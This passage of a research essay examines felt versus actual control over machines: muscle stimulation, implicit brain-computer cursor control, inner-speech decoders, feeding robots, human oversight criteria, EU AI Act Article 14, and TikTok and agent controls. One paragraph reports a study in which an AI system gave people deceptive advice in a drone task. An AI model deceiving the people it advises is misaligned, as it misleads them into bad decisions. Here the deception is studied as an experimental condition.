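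*Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used the first electrical activity in the person's muscle to trigger the stimulation. Twelve people completed 1,080 trials in which they had to press a sensor or refrain from pressing it. The device recognised their intention with an F1 score of about 0.95 and made them roughly 25 milliseconds faster, and they kept their sense of agency. That feeling had a better basis than in the 2019 study, because people who decided not to press usually received no stimulation. Waiting for muscle activity gave people more control over whether the finger moved, but it lost most of the 80-millisecond gain.

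The exact timings should not carry over to a feeding robot, because its arm takes seconds to arrive and people can distinguish it from their own body far more easily than they can tell a stimulated tap from a voluntary one. The order of events probably still matters. A diner could feel that she caused the arm to move if it sets off just after she starts to want a bite, but she should feel that the robot acted on its own if it sets off before she has thought of eating. A designer could therefore make diners feel more in control by adding a short pause before the arm moves, without making the robot any more responsive.

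### Is the feeling a mistake?

One can reasonably object to calling all these feelings illusions, because people usually care more about outcomes than about the mechanism that produces them. A passenger who gives a taxi driver an address has some control over where she ends up, although she never touches the wheel. Similarly, if someone wants to tap a target and her finger taps it, she gets what she intended. Perhaps she can fairly say "I did it" even if a current moved her finger slightly early.

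The steering task supports the objection best. On a trial in which a student pressed no wrong keys, the computer ignored none of her key presses, and the dot went exactly where she sent it. It would be odd to say she did not control its path merely because the computer would have ignored a wrong one.

But the taxi passenger can give a different address, and the car will go there. The participants in most of these experiments had no such power:

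| Experiment | If the person had changed her mind | What the machine would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Random cursor | Imagined the other hand | Carried on as before |
| Shared body, 0% control | Reached for another sphere | Followed the partner |
| Steering a dot with help | Steered away from the square | Ignored the key presses |
| Stimulation at a fixed time | Decided not to tap | Moved the finger anyway |
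| Stimulation triggered by the muscle | Decided not to press | Usually done nothing |

A person's sense of agency over the outcome is justified when the machine would follow a change in her goal. If the machine only happens to share her goal, she gets the result she wants but has no control over which result she gets. The wording of the question also matters. "I got the cursor to the correct side" may be partly true on a trial where the computer helped, but "I was controlling the cursor I saw" is false whenever the cursor moved at random, even if the movement served her purpose.

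By this test, a WAFFLE user's sense of control can be accurate at one point in a bite and mistaken at another. If the arm is still far away when she decides to wait, she can usually stop it by starting to talk. In the home version, deciding to wait when the fork is 4 centimetres from her mouth has no effect, although she may feel just as much in control.

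## When do people influence a machine without feeling it?

People can also influence a machine without knowing it. In one experiment, participants' brain responses moved a cursor towards a target, even though the participants believed they had no effect on it.

### A cursor guided by unnoticed approval

In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (2016), Zander, Krol and colleagues showed 19 people a grid of 16 points with a target in one corner. About every three seconds, a cursor jumped to a neighbouring point. Participants pressed one of two keys to indicate whether each jump was acceptable for reaching the target. The computer logged the key presses but did not use them to move the cursor. Meanwhile, 64 electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity.

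For the first 600 jumps, the cursor moved at random. The researchers used brain recordings from these jumps to train a classifier for each person. The classifier learned to distinguish responses to jumps straight towards the target from responses to jumps at least 135° off course, using the signal from 50 to 450 milliseconds after each jump.

Sixteen of the participants then continued with the classifier switched on. When it labelled a response as approval, the computer made the cursor more likely to jump in that direction again. When it labelled a response as disapproval, that direction became less likely. The cursor started out moving at random and gradually came to favour one direction. These are the median numbers of jumps it took to reach the target:

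| Cursor | 16-point grid | 36-point grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27 | 90 |
| Guided by brain responses | 13 | 23 |
| Simulated, with every jump labelled correctly | 10 | 14 |

The brain signal closed 82% of the gap between random and perfectly guided movement on the small grid and 88% on the large one, although the classifier had no training data from the large grid. Moving the cursor this way was still slow. The target on the small grid was only two diagonal jumps from the start, so someone with arrow keys could have reached it in about six seconds at the same pace, instead of about 40. The guidance also failed for seven participants, who each had one small grid on which the cursor used up its permitted jumps without reaching the target.

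Zander and colleagues report that participants were unaware of having any influence on the cursor, even though the researchers had explained the nature of the experiment and how they would record the data before participants signed a consent form. The main article describes no interview or questionnaire that established this, and it gives no ratings of felt control. Participants could have felt slightly responsible when the cursor headed for the correct corner, as people did when they watched a helper's arms in the mirror experiment. They could also have thought their key presses were moving the cursor, although 600 random jumps had given them good reason to think the keys did nothing.

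### Approval or attention?

People want the cursor to jump towards the target, but such a jump may also stand out because they are paying attention to the target. The classifier might therefore have detected what caught their attention (salience) rather than what they wanted (valence). Krol, Zander and others tried to separate the two in *Salience versus valence in implicit cursor control*, part of a later project on the method's limits.

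The experiment used a grid with only the centre point highlighted. The cursor was supposed to reach the centre in one condition and avoid it in the other, so visually identical jumps were welcome in one and unwelcome in the other. An abstract in the programme of *The Second Neuroadaptive Technology Conference* (Society for Neuroadaptive Technology, 2019) gives results for the first eight participants. The classifier distinguished jumps towards the centre from jumps away from it with 83% accuracy when the centre was the goal and 71% when it was to be avoided.

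If the classifier had relied only on how the jumps looked, its accuracy should have been the same in both conditions. Activity traced to visual areas differed between jumps towards and away from the centre, regardless of the goal. Activity traced to a frontal area also differed with the goal, though later. The researchers concluded that both salience and valence contribute to the signal.

The difference in accuracy is indirect evidence, because people may pay closer attention when hoping for something than when hoping to avoid it. A stricter test would be to train the classifier with the centre as the goal and then use it when the goal is to avoid the centre. Its labels for the same jumps should reverse if it detects approval and stay the same if it detects salience.

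The project's final report, *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing* (DFG, the German Research Foundation), states that the project demonstrated that subjective value judgements can be decoded without a person's awareness. The data come from eight people and do not support so firm a claim. Decoding was also limited in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, a feasibility study with written text. Brain responses suggested when a word was morally significant to the reader, but it was difficult to tell agreement from disagreement. A machine that detects only significance could give people more of what they object to.

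### Stopping the robot by accident

People helped the cursor reach its target without noticing their influence, but diners using WAFFLE accidentally delayed their own food. A diner who opened her mouth for the food and saw the arm stop just before reaching her could easily have blamed the robot.

In the home trials, Padmanabha and colleagues made the arm always complete the last 5 centimetres. This removed the diner's accidental influence over that distance, but also her ability to stop the arm on purpose, because both kinds of stop came through the same two sensors and the software could not distinguish them.

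Whether this is a good trade depends on how often each kind of stop occurs and how much it matters. Suppose that in 100 bites, diners would stop the arm by accident 30 times and need to stop it once. The rule would prevent the 30 accidental stops but also block the one that was needed. That may be acceptable if the diner only wanted to finish a sentence, but not if she has started to choke. The man in the home trials had limited movement in his head and neck and needed the robot to place food inside his mouth, so he could not easily have moved out of its way. The robot's safety features do not replace the ability to refuse a bite. A separate stop signal that worked all the way to the mouth would have prevented the accidental stops and still let diners refuse.

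Designers of gaze interfaces met a similar problem decades earlier. People use their eyes mainly to take in information, so if a computer selects whatever users look at, they can't read a menu without activating its items. Researchers call this the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched into gold.

To prevent accidental selections, gaze-controlled interfaces often select an item only after the user has looked at it for a set time. If that time is half a second, someone who studies an unfamiliar icon for 0.8 seconds still selects it by accident. Raising it to one second prevents that error but adds half a second to every deliberate selection. Users can also point with their eyes and confirm with a second signal, which makes the selection an explicit command again. Zander and others took this approach in 2010, combining gaze with a brain-computer interface.

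Gaze users tend to notice accidental selections because these happen where they are looking. They can learn what caused a selection from where it happened, a clue the cursor participants did not have.

### Words that people did not mean to say

Speech decoders raise the same problem, but with more private information. Some people with paralysis have electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the muscles of speech, and software turns their attempts to speak into words. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with such implants. Silently imagining words produced brain activity similar to that of trying to say them, but weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech decoded imagined speech better than chance.

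Kunz and colleagues then tested whether they could detect inner speech that nobody had asked for. One woman memorised a row of three arrows, waited, and then moved a joystick in those directions. During the wait, software could identify the arrows better than chance from activity in a speech area of her brain, probably because she was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". It could not identify them when she had only one arrow to remember, or when a line drawing showed the movements. A second participant showed a weaker effect. In another task, two people counted shapes of a particular colour, and the numbers the software decoded tended to rise as they counted.

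These fragments of thought came from tasks that encourage people to use words. When participants thought freely about a topic, the output was mostly gibberish. But a device that said even one fragment aloud, such as a number someone was trying to remember, would be speaking for that person without permission.

Kunz and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to train a decoder of attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. In tests on recorded data, this blocked inner speech without harming the decoding of attempted speech. However, users then have to keep attempting to speak, which is tiring. The second was to keep a decoder of inner speech locked until the user silently said a keyword. According to Michigan Public's *These brain implants speak your mind* (2025), the researchers chose "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang" because it seldom comes up in conversation. In live tests with one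 participant, the system was 98.75% accurate at detecting whether she had said the keyword.

Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy, told Michigan Public that safeguards like the keyword assume more control over our thoughts than we may have, and pointed to the numbers decoded during counting. Nobody had asked those participants to keep the numbers to themselves, so the counting task doesn't show that the keyword would fail. Her objection is stronger once the user has unlocked the decoder, because a stray thought can then reach it along with the sentence the user means to say, and people can't easily stop themselves from thinking.

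The keyword lets the user set a rule for when her inner speech counts as input, but it does not let her approve each sentence. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that users have explicit control over when the device is active, which messages it releases and what data it keeps. Showing the user each sentence on a screen before a loudspeaker voices it would give her control over its release. Companies are also developing such devices, and Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, describes a trial implant that recreates the voice a patient had before illness.

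### Does unnoticed influence count as control?

An automatic door opens for someone who walks past without wanting to go in. She has affected the door, but it would be odd to say she controlled it. If she notices the sensor, she can start opening the door on purpose. The cursor participants could not use their influence on purpose while they were unaware of it.

Even people who know they are influencing a machine may not be able to control that influence. According to the DFG report, people have very little control over their emotional states and cannot prevent a computer from detecting and using them. The cursor might be easier to steer, because the brain response seems to depend partly on the person's goal. A participant who knew how the system worked might move the cursor to another corner just by deciding that she wanted it there, though Zander and colleagues did not test this.

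Unnoticed influence can serve a person's wishes even when the person is not steering. The cursor came to favour the right direction for each of the four possible target corners, so it would have gone elsewhere if the participant had been aiming for a different corner. The participant therefore had more influence than people with a 0% share of the virtual body. Similarly, a good waiter refills a glass when a guest glances at it, and the guest gets what she wants without asking. Zander and colleagues argue that implicit input spares people the work of making a conscious decision and translating it into a command. This could matter a great deal to someone who finds every command exhausting.

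However, the participants had a single goal, set by the researchers. Outside the laboratory, people's immediate reactions often conflict with what they want overall. Zander and colleagues imagine an electronic book that changes its story according to the reader's emotional responses, perhaps without her knowing. A reader who chose the book because she wanted a tragedy might be distressed when the hero is in danger, and the software might respond by making the story safer. She would have influenced the story throughout and still ended up with a book she didn't want. If she didn't know that her reactions were changing the story, she would have no reason to correct it.

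In some cases, an unnoticed signal may serve people's goals better than their deliberate choices. An abstract by Christopher Baker in the programme of *The Fifth Neuroadaptive Technology Conference* (Society for Neuroadaptive Technology, 2026) describes a virtual reality drone task in which an AI system gave deceptive advice. People's decisions tended to follow the bad advice, but their brain responses still carried correct information. In simulated team decisions, a method that used the brain signals was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 42.6% for ordinary voting. A team that wants the right answer has reason to use such a system. But each member would then influence the decision through a response she did not choose, and the system could overrule her deliberate vote.

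Unnoticed influence is therefore control only in the weakest sense. People can get what they want through it if the designers have chosen the right signal and the right use for that signal, but it gives them no way to require either.

### Consent and mental privacy

Agreeing to a recording is different from agreeing to what a machine does with it. The cursor participants had consented to the recording of their brain activity but did not know it was moving the cursor. Zander and colleagues warn that relying on automatic responses endangers informed consent, and they argue that users should always have full access to information about the system's goals and actions. They also point out that such a system could choose what to show people in order to provoke informative reactions. A person would then reveal her preferences to a machine that had set up the situation for that purpose.

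At the Society for Neuroadaptive Technology's 2019 conference, Krol and Zander proposed defining a "user" as someone who has agreed to the interaction and has not withdrawn that agreement. Under this definition, a user need not approve every inference. For example, a diner can agree to let a robot respond to her chewing and then forget about it during the meal. But she can withdraw her agreement only if she knows that the system is running and how to turn it off.

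Withdrawing can be hard even for people who know they are influencing a machine, particularly at work. In an abstract for the Society for Neuroadaptive Technology's 2026 conference, Aida Ponce Del Castillo argues that brain signals linked to an identifiable worker are personal data under European Union law. If they reveal something about the worker's health, stricter rules apply, and consent is a "structurally fragile" basis for using them because of the employer's power over the worker. An employee who is told that a headset will only adjust her workload may agree because she is afraid to refuse.

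## Can users notice and correct a wrong inference?

A user who knows that a robot interprets her behaviour, and has agreed to it, still has to notice and correct its mistakes. This can be hard for someone with limited movement. She may be looking elsewhere when the robot's arm starts moving, and she may only be able to correct it with the same kinds of signals it has just misread.

### What effective oversight requires

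Oversight is a person's ability to understand what a system is doing, judge it and intervene effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that people are effective overseers if and only if they have causal power (they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation), self-control (they can decide on an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to reduce the risk).

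Most of their examples come from work, such as a person watching a factory robot or checking hiring software. But a diner using a feeding robot oversees a machine that is putting a fork in her own mouth. Suppose she can move only her head, and she pauses mid-sentence to think. The robot interprets her silence as readiness for the next bite and brings the food.

She has causal power if talking again stops the arm. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to have an effect, such as a broken stop button. With the home version of WAFFLE, talking became a pseudo-option in the last 5 centimetres. People may sense when they lack a real option. *Don't blame me* (2026), an oversight study that ended in a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding concerns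 what they felt, so people who wrongly believe a button works might answer differently.

To have epistemic access, the diner must know that the arm is coming because she fell silent, that talking will stop it, and roughly how long stopping takes. She doesn't need to know about the neural network. Gupta and colleagues think a rough intuition may be enough for her to feel in control, which is less than epistemic access requires. Someone who senses that CRAFTT reacts to her face could feel in control without knowing which expression makes the arm back off.

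Self-control includes keeping one's attention on the task, and Sterz and colleagues give a seizure as one way a person can lose self-control. A diner whose muscles lock as she tries to turn away has decided to stop the robot arm but cannot carry out that decision. Sterz and colleagues count slamming a stop button in a split second as self-controlled, though they concede that one could call it a mere jolt. It is similarly unclear whether flinching from the fork counts as self-controlled.

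Fitting intentions seem the easiest condition to meet here, since a diner doesn't want a fork in her mouth while she is swallowing. But she might accept an unwanted bite to avoid interrupting a friend, and a carer watching on her behalf might want the meal to be over.

### Noticing the mistake

Collier and colleagues asked people to compare the amount of help in two trials. Most could not tell the trials apart when the arbitration weight α differed by 0.1, but most answered correctly when it differed by 0.2 or more. The threshold for noticing a difference therefore seems to lie between 0.1 and 0.2, but this estimate is rough because each person judged each difference only once.

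Participants also compared two trials in succession, whereas a user at home has only one. A change in α is harder to see when the user's and the robot's commands nearly agree. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 shifts the arm's direction by 23° if the commands are perpendicular, but by only 6° if they are 30° apart.

The robot in this test always had the right goal, so the threshold describes how well people notice extra help, not a wrong inference. An arm heading for the wrong object may be obvious, or it may look right for most of the way. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues give the example of a fork and a spoon that lie close together in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*. If the two are 10 centimetres apart and half a metre from the gripper, an arm moving at 0.1 metres per second is halfway there after 2.5 seconds, and its path to the fork is still only 5 centimetres from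 the path to the spoon.

People also stop checking for errors. Sterz and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking information oneself. It is especially likely when the machine is reliable, because it is then rational to attend to something else. If nothing goes wrong for some time, people can develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness".

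Suppose a feeding robot misreads its user once in 50 bites. If she watches every approach, she makes 49 unnecessary checks for each error she catches. If she watches only half of them, she misses 10 errors in every 1,000 bites. Now suppose a better robot errs once in 500 bites and she watches only one approach in ten. She misses about 2 errors in every 1,000 bites, so she is safer, but she misses 90% of the errors instead of 50%. If the better robot's few errors are the dangerous ones, she has little protection against them.

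These rates are invented, and a diner has more at stake than most people who monitor machines at work. But much of the appeal of a robot that reads implicit signals is not having to watch it. The woman who used WAFFLE at home told Padmanabha and colleagues, "I didn't have to think about it." *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making oversight a stimulating task so that people stay attentive. That makes sense in a control room, but at dinner it would take away the benefit of not having to think about the robot.

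Practice may help. According to Sterz and colleagues, people who see a system's errors in training can become better at spotting them later, though research on such measures has given inconsistent results. WAFFLE's users practised the behaviour that pauses the arm. A practice session could also include a deliberate misreading of the user's signal, to show users what one looks like and how far the arm travels before it stops.

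### Stopping in time

Leaving out the distance needed for braking, the arm travels this far after the user notices a problem:

stopping distance = speed × (reaction time + sensing time)

If the arm moves at 0.1 metres per second, the top speed in Collier and colleagues' study, it travels 15 centimetres before the software registers the diner's response. She takes half a second to react, and the software needs a full one-second window of data, so the distance is 0.1 × (0.5 + 1.0) = 0.15 metres.

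When Padmanabha and colleagues collected their training data, the robot waited about 38 centimetres from the mouth, a distance it would cover in 3.8 seconds at the assumed speed. If the arm stops responding to the diner in the last 5 centimetres, she must notice the problem while the food is still 20 centimetres away, so she has only the first 1.8 seconds of the approach to do so.

Allowing a full second for sensing is cautious, because half a window of talking might be enough to change the prediction. The half second allowed for her reaction is optimistic, since she may not be watching. If she is looking at a friend and notices two seconds late, the arm travels 35 centimetres, nearly the whole approach.

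Other ways of stopping would be faster. The sensing times here are assumptions, and the reaction time is half a second throughout:

| Way of stopping | Sensing time | Distance at 0.1 m/s | Distance at 0.05 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking or chewing | 1 s | 15 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Looking at a stop symbol | 0.5 s | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| Pressing a switch | 0.05 s | 5.5 cm | 2.8 cm |

Halving the speed halves every distance but makes each approach 3.8 seconds longer, adding about 76 seconds to a meal of 20 bites. The extra time seems worth it for a user who cannot press a switch.

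Besides being faster, a separate stop signal can still work when the sensor behind the implicit one fails. If the arm is coming because the throat microphone missed quiet chewing, a diner who chews harder to stop it is relying on the sensor that just failed. Suppose the implicit stop fails in 10% of attempts and a switch fails in 2%. If the failures are independent, both fail together in 0.2% of attempts. A second stop signal that used the same microphone would lose most of this benefit, because a loose microphone would disable both.

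Many people who need a feeding robot cannot reach a switch, and the signals they can give instead vary. The man in WAFFLE's home trials had limited head and neck movement, but in an earlier study he had triggered bites by nodding. The woman could move her left arm enough to control a computer cursor. People also nod in conversation, and saying "stop" is difficult with a full mouth. For some people, gaze may be the only quick signal left, and it works only while the camera can see their eyes.

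An arm that moves only while the user keeps up a signal, like the one in WAFFLE's data collection, also stops if she tires or the sensor connection fails. But keeping up a signal for every bite is tiring, and a spasm could hold a switch down. Giving the stop switch to an attentive companion instead would make the meal safer, but the companion would then decide when to stop the arm.

### What European law requires

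The current text of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires makers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

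The words "similar procedure" could include a nod or a glance. What counts as a "safe state" would need some thought, because an arm that stops with the fork between someone's teeth is not safe. Article 14 sets no maximum stopping time and does not specify whether the person using an assistive robot or a carer should oversee it.

Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in Article 14, but little in it corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They also point out that the article covers understanding a system's output but does not mention its input. This omission is serious for robots that act on implicit signals, because a diner who does not know which behaviour the robot reads cannot work out why it is approaching or how to stop it.

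A robot could count as high-risk under the EU AI Act because of its use or its product type. The high-risk uses in Annex III include biometrics, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). CRAFTT, which infers comfort and stress from the face, could count as biometrics if regulators treat it as emotion recognition. WAFFLE, which estimates when the next bite is due, is a less obvious case.

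The product route covers AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them, among other products. A July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. A maker could argue that bite timing is assistance, whereas software meant to prevent collisions with the face would have a safety function.

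EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, explains that the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for such AI to the machinery rules. Similar feeding arms could therefore face different rules depending on whether they count as medical devices or machinery.

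The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, so Article 14 was not yet enforceable in December 2026. These are the dates that matter for robots that read emotion:

| Applies from | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, with limited exceptions |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people about emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14, for high-risk uses in Annex III, including biometrics |
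| 2 August 2028 | Article 14, for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

According to Legal 500, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A robot sold in 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 14.

The duty to inform described in Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) could affect robots like CRAFTT sooner. If such a robot legally counts as an emotion recognition system, an organisation that uses it will have to tell people that it reads their emotions. They would then know more about the robot than CRAFTT's participants did, but the duty would not give them a way to stop it.

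### Which remedies help?

Designers have several ways to help users catch and correct errors. Some affect how much control people feel, some affect what they can do, and all of them add some work:

| Remedy | Felt control | Actual control | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the inferred goal | Probably raises it | Probably makes steering easier | Attending to a display |
| Asking when unsure | Unknown | Prevents some wrong actions | Answering questions |
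| Thresholds set by the user | Unknown | Adds rule-setting | Trying out settings |
| Teaching by the user | Higher in one survey | Adds rule-setting if the robot learns correctly | Giving demonstrations |
| Explicit override | Probably raises it | Adds a veto if it is fast and within reach | Little, unless the user must hold it |

Only showing the inferred goal has experimental support on both counts. Hoegerman and colleagues had 10 people use a gamepad to guide a robot arm to a green cube, with and without a screen that displayed the percentage probability the robot assigned to each possible goal. Participants gave less input with the display and preferred it. In an online version, 25 people watched the arm start to move and chose whether to correct it. They were more willing to let it continue when they could see the percentages.

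Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people with a display are more likely to intervene when the robot is wrong and to let go when it is right. The results support the claim about letting go better than the claim about intervening, because the paper gives no separate figures for wrong inferences. People with a display gave less input overall, but this could also mean that they trusted it too much. Each trial ended only when the robot reached the correct goal, so nobody could miss an error permanently.

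They then changed how the robot interprets input. The ordinary rule, like the formula that Liu and colleagues use, assumes that people try to get closer to their goal without much effort. The new rule multiplies the cost of effort by the robot's displayed belief in that goal, so a push against a confident wrong belief counts as stronger evidence. Suppose the screen shows 80% for the cup and 20% for the bowl, and the user pushes one unit straight towards the bowl without changing the distance to the cup. If the constant that scales these costs is 1, the ordinary rule multiplies the odds in favour of the bowl by e¹ ≈ 2.7, and the belief in the cup falls to 60%. The new rule multiplies them by e^1.6 ≈ 5.0, and the belief in the cup falls to 45%, which makes the bowl the more likely goal.

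Twelve people tried the new rule in three kitchen tasks. In every task they needed fewer inputs than with the ordinary rule, and they rated the robot as easier to control. The ratings are evidence of how much control people felt they had, and the lower input count suggests that steering took less work. But the new rule also gives the robot a growing share of control while the user does nothing, and a user who tires quickly may be doing nothing out of exhaustion rather than approval.

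A feeding robot could announce each approach with a soft tone 1.5 seconds before it moves. A diner who reacted at once could then cancel the movement before it began, even by talking. The wait would add 30 seconds to a meal of 20 bites.

**Asking when unsure** keeps the robot from acting on a weak guess. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the machine proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the machine acts, and if it has several, a person chooses. For certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they chose from such a set.

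A robot that is 84% sure the user wants the cup might ask "cup or bowl?", while one that is 93% sure would act without asking. Asking only when unsure does not catch confident mistakes, such as those caused by idle glances. The question also needs "neither" as an option, and the robot should wait if it gets no reply. Frequent questions would be a burden, since WAFFLE's laboratory participants found it distracting when the robot asked them to open their mouths for each bite. A robot that was unsure about a quarter of the bites in a 20-bite meal would ask five questions.

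**Thresholds set by the user** let people control the robot's general behaviour. WAFFLE's two home users chose opposite ends of the assertiveness scale, so no single setting would have been close to both choices. However, neither user compared how much control they felt at different settings. A threshold also cannot correct one particular mistake, and a more cautious setting prevents some unwanted approaches but delays some wanted ones.

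Users may also not bother to adjust a setting. When Collier and colleagues gave people a dial for α, only 15.6% of trials included a change large enough to notice, perhaps because using the dial during the task took too much mental effort. A setting that people choose before a meal avoids this problem, as long as they can easily change it later.

The main evidence for **teaching by the user** is the survey by Yang and colleagues, which is about the agency people expect to feel, not their actual control. Teaching would let users set rules that designers had not thought of, such as waiting while a companion speaks. But the robot might learn the wrong rule from a few bites, given how inconsistently people used the button in WAFFLE's data collection.

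Gupta and colleagues recommend implicit control for tasks that burden users or where comfort matters, if people can easily understand how their behaviour affects the robot. They also advise designers to balance adaptation with predictability and to reach a minimum level of reliability. They suggest that this minimum depends on the user, because people who would otherwise need a caregiver may still feel in control of a somewhat unreliable robot.

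This may be right about felt control, but using it to decide how reliable a robot needs to be would be dangerous, because the users who forgive the most errors may also be the least able to stop them. Reliability requirements should depend on what happens when the robot is wrong and on how quickly the individual user can intervene.

Gupta and colleagues also suggest combining implicit control with an **explicit override**. They did not test one, but there are strong reasons to include it, because it lets users veto an action even when the robot's inference is wrong and takes almost no work until someone needs it. Several WAFFLE participants wanted a clear signal of their own, so an override would probably make them feel more in control. A broken override could also make them feel more in control, which is a good reason for users to test the stop signal before each meal, with the arm still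 far from the mouth.

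## Does software that infers what people want show the same gap?

People can also feel more or less in control of software than they are. Some have felt in control because of settings that did nothing, and others have felt less in control when an AI made suggestions they were free to reject. The evidence is weaker than for robots because most studies of software measure either what people feel or what their actions change, but not both.

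### What the software goes by

TikTok's recommender chooses the short videos in each person's "For You" feed using explicit signals, such as likes and follows, and implicit ones, such as how long someone watches. Many social networks have new users begin by choosing whom to follow, but TikTok starts by inferring what they want from viewing time, as Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. The company advises people to "simply use and enjoy the app". But someone who watches a video to the end because it appals her gives the same viewing-time signal as someone who loves it.

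A writing assistant that continues a draft goes by the text already there, which the writer produced as part of a story and not as an instruction. An AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps, uses the request, the files it is working on and the conversation so far. All three kinds of software give people influence, but they differ in what else they offer:

| Software | Steering | Veto | Rule-setting |
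|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's feed | Searching, following, marking videos "Not Interested" | Skipping a video once it appears | Keyword filters |
| Assistant that continues a draft | Changing the draft | Deleting the new text | Settings for tone or style, if they work |
| Agent that proposes a plan | Answering its questions, editing the plan | Declining to run the plan | Deciding when it must plan first |

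### Does "Not Interested" change the feed?

Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok's feed with automated accounts on simulated Android phones. To establish an interest, an account searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. When the topic was cooking, cooking videos made up 44.5% of the feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%.

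The researchers then copied a cooking account's viewing history to new accounts and made the copies behave differently. This tests influence directly, because the accounts started with the same history and differed only in their later behavior.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them within two seconds | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

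The last figure did not differ reliably from that of an account with no established interests. The button therefore worked, even though the account had watched each video before rejecting it. In 15 further runs with cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced the topic more than skipping did in ten, and about as much in the other five.

The effect often didn't last. In 11 of the 15 runs, accounts that had been skipping a topic and then began watching it again soon saw more of it than accounts that kept skipping. After "Not Interested", this happened in two of five runs for cooking and two of five for fitness. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse and treat it as a weakness in users' control. But these accounts had gone back to watching the topic, and a feed that responds to its user should then show more of it. An account that stopped pressing the button but kept skipping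 would have shown whether the topic returns by itself.

The relapses matter most to people who want the feed to help them keep to a decision. Someone trying to give up gambling might mark every betting video "Not Interested" and then watch a few on a bad evening. The button lets her influence what the feed shows, but it doesn't set a rule that still applies after she watches those videos. A keyword filter might, though the audit did not test one.

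Many users doubt that the button works at all. Kaplan and colleagues cite interview studies in which people said it failed to stop unwanted videos. These people may be underrating their control, or the button may have reduced those videos by less than they wanted. For someone distressed by dieting videos, even one in 20 could be too many. Other users may never have found the button, which appears only in the "Share" menu or after a long press on the video.

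The audit also fits earlier findings. According to *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), Ricks and McCrosky did the first quantitative study of such buttons on YouTube in 2022. "Don't recommend this channel" worked best, leaving later suggestions least similar to the unwanted videos. *AutoLike* (2025) describes an analysis of real TikTok data which found that 30% to 50% of videos were personalised. If so, at least half of what people saw had no traceable link to their own behaviour.

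### Settings that do nothing and settings that people don't use

Vaccaro et al. found in 2018 that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. That finding is about satisfaction, but researchers in a later study of writers asked about control.

Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, gave each of 18 writers one of three assistants that looked different but continued a draft in nearly the same way. Six writers had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity, none of which affected the text. One of them said changing the settings gave them more control over their work. Another turned down two sliders halfway through and noticed that hardly anything changed. The title comes from a participant's story about a pancake mix whose makers told buyers to add an unnecessary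 egg so that they would feel they had done some of the cooking.

This is weaker evidence than a comparison of ratings would be, because the researchers interviewed people and did not ask them to score their control. Some of the positive comments also sound like approval of settings in general. The writers could steer the assistant by changing the draft, which changed what it wrote next, but only five of the 18 talked about guiding it this way. The others may have done so without thinking of it as control.

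People can also leave working settings unused. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people do one spreadsheet task with an agent that started work immediately and another with a "Plan Mode", in which the agent first asked questions and then displayed a plan of up to seven steps. People could edit or reorder the steps, or run the plan only up to a chosen step. Two people edited the plan on the screen and six ran part of it, yet 14 praised being able to edit or rearrange it as a way to control or steer the agent. The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without Plan Mode.

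Kumar and colleagues slightly exaggerate when they say that participants "almost never" used these features, since a quarter of them ran part of a plan. The participants' sense of control was not an illusion, because they could have changed the plan, just as a diner who never presses a working stop button can still stop the robot. They also steered the agent by answering 88 of its 99 questions. Those answers contained 44% of the requirements they gave it and may have contributed to their sense of control.

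Some doubt remains. Only ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan, either on the screen or by asking in the chat, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that automation bias played a part. A deliberate mistake in the plan would have shown whether people were checking it. The tutorial also demonstrated the planning features, which may have prompted some of the praise.

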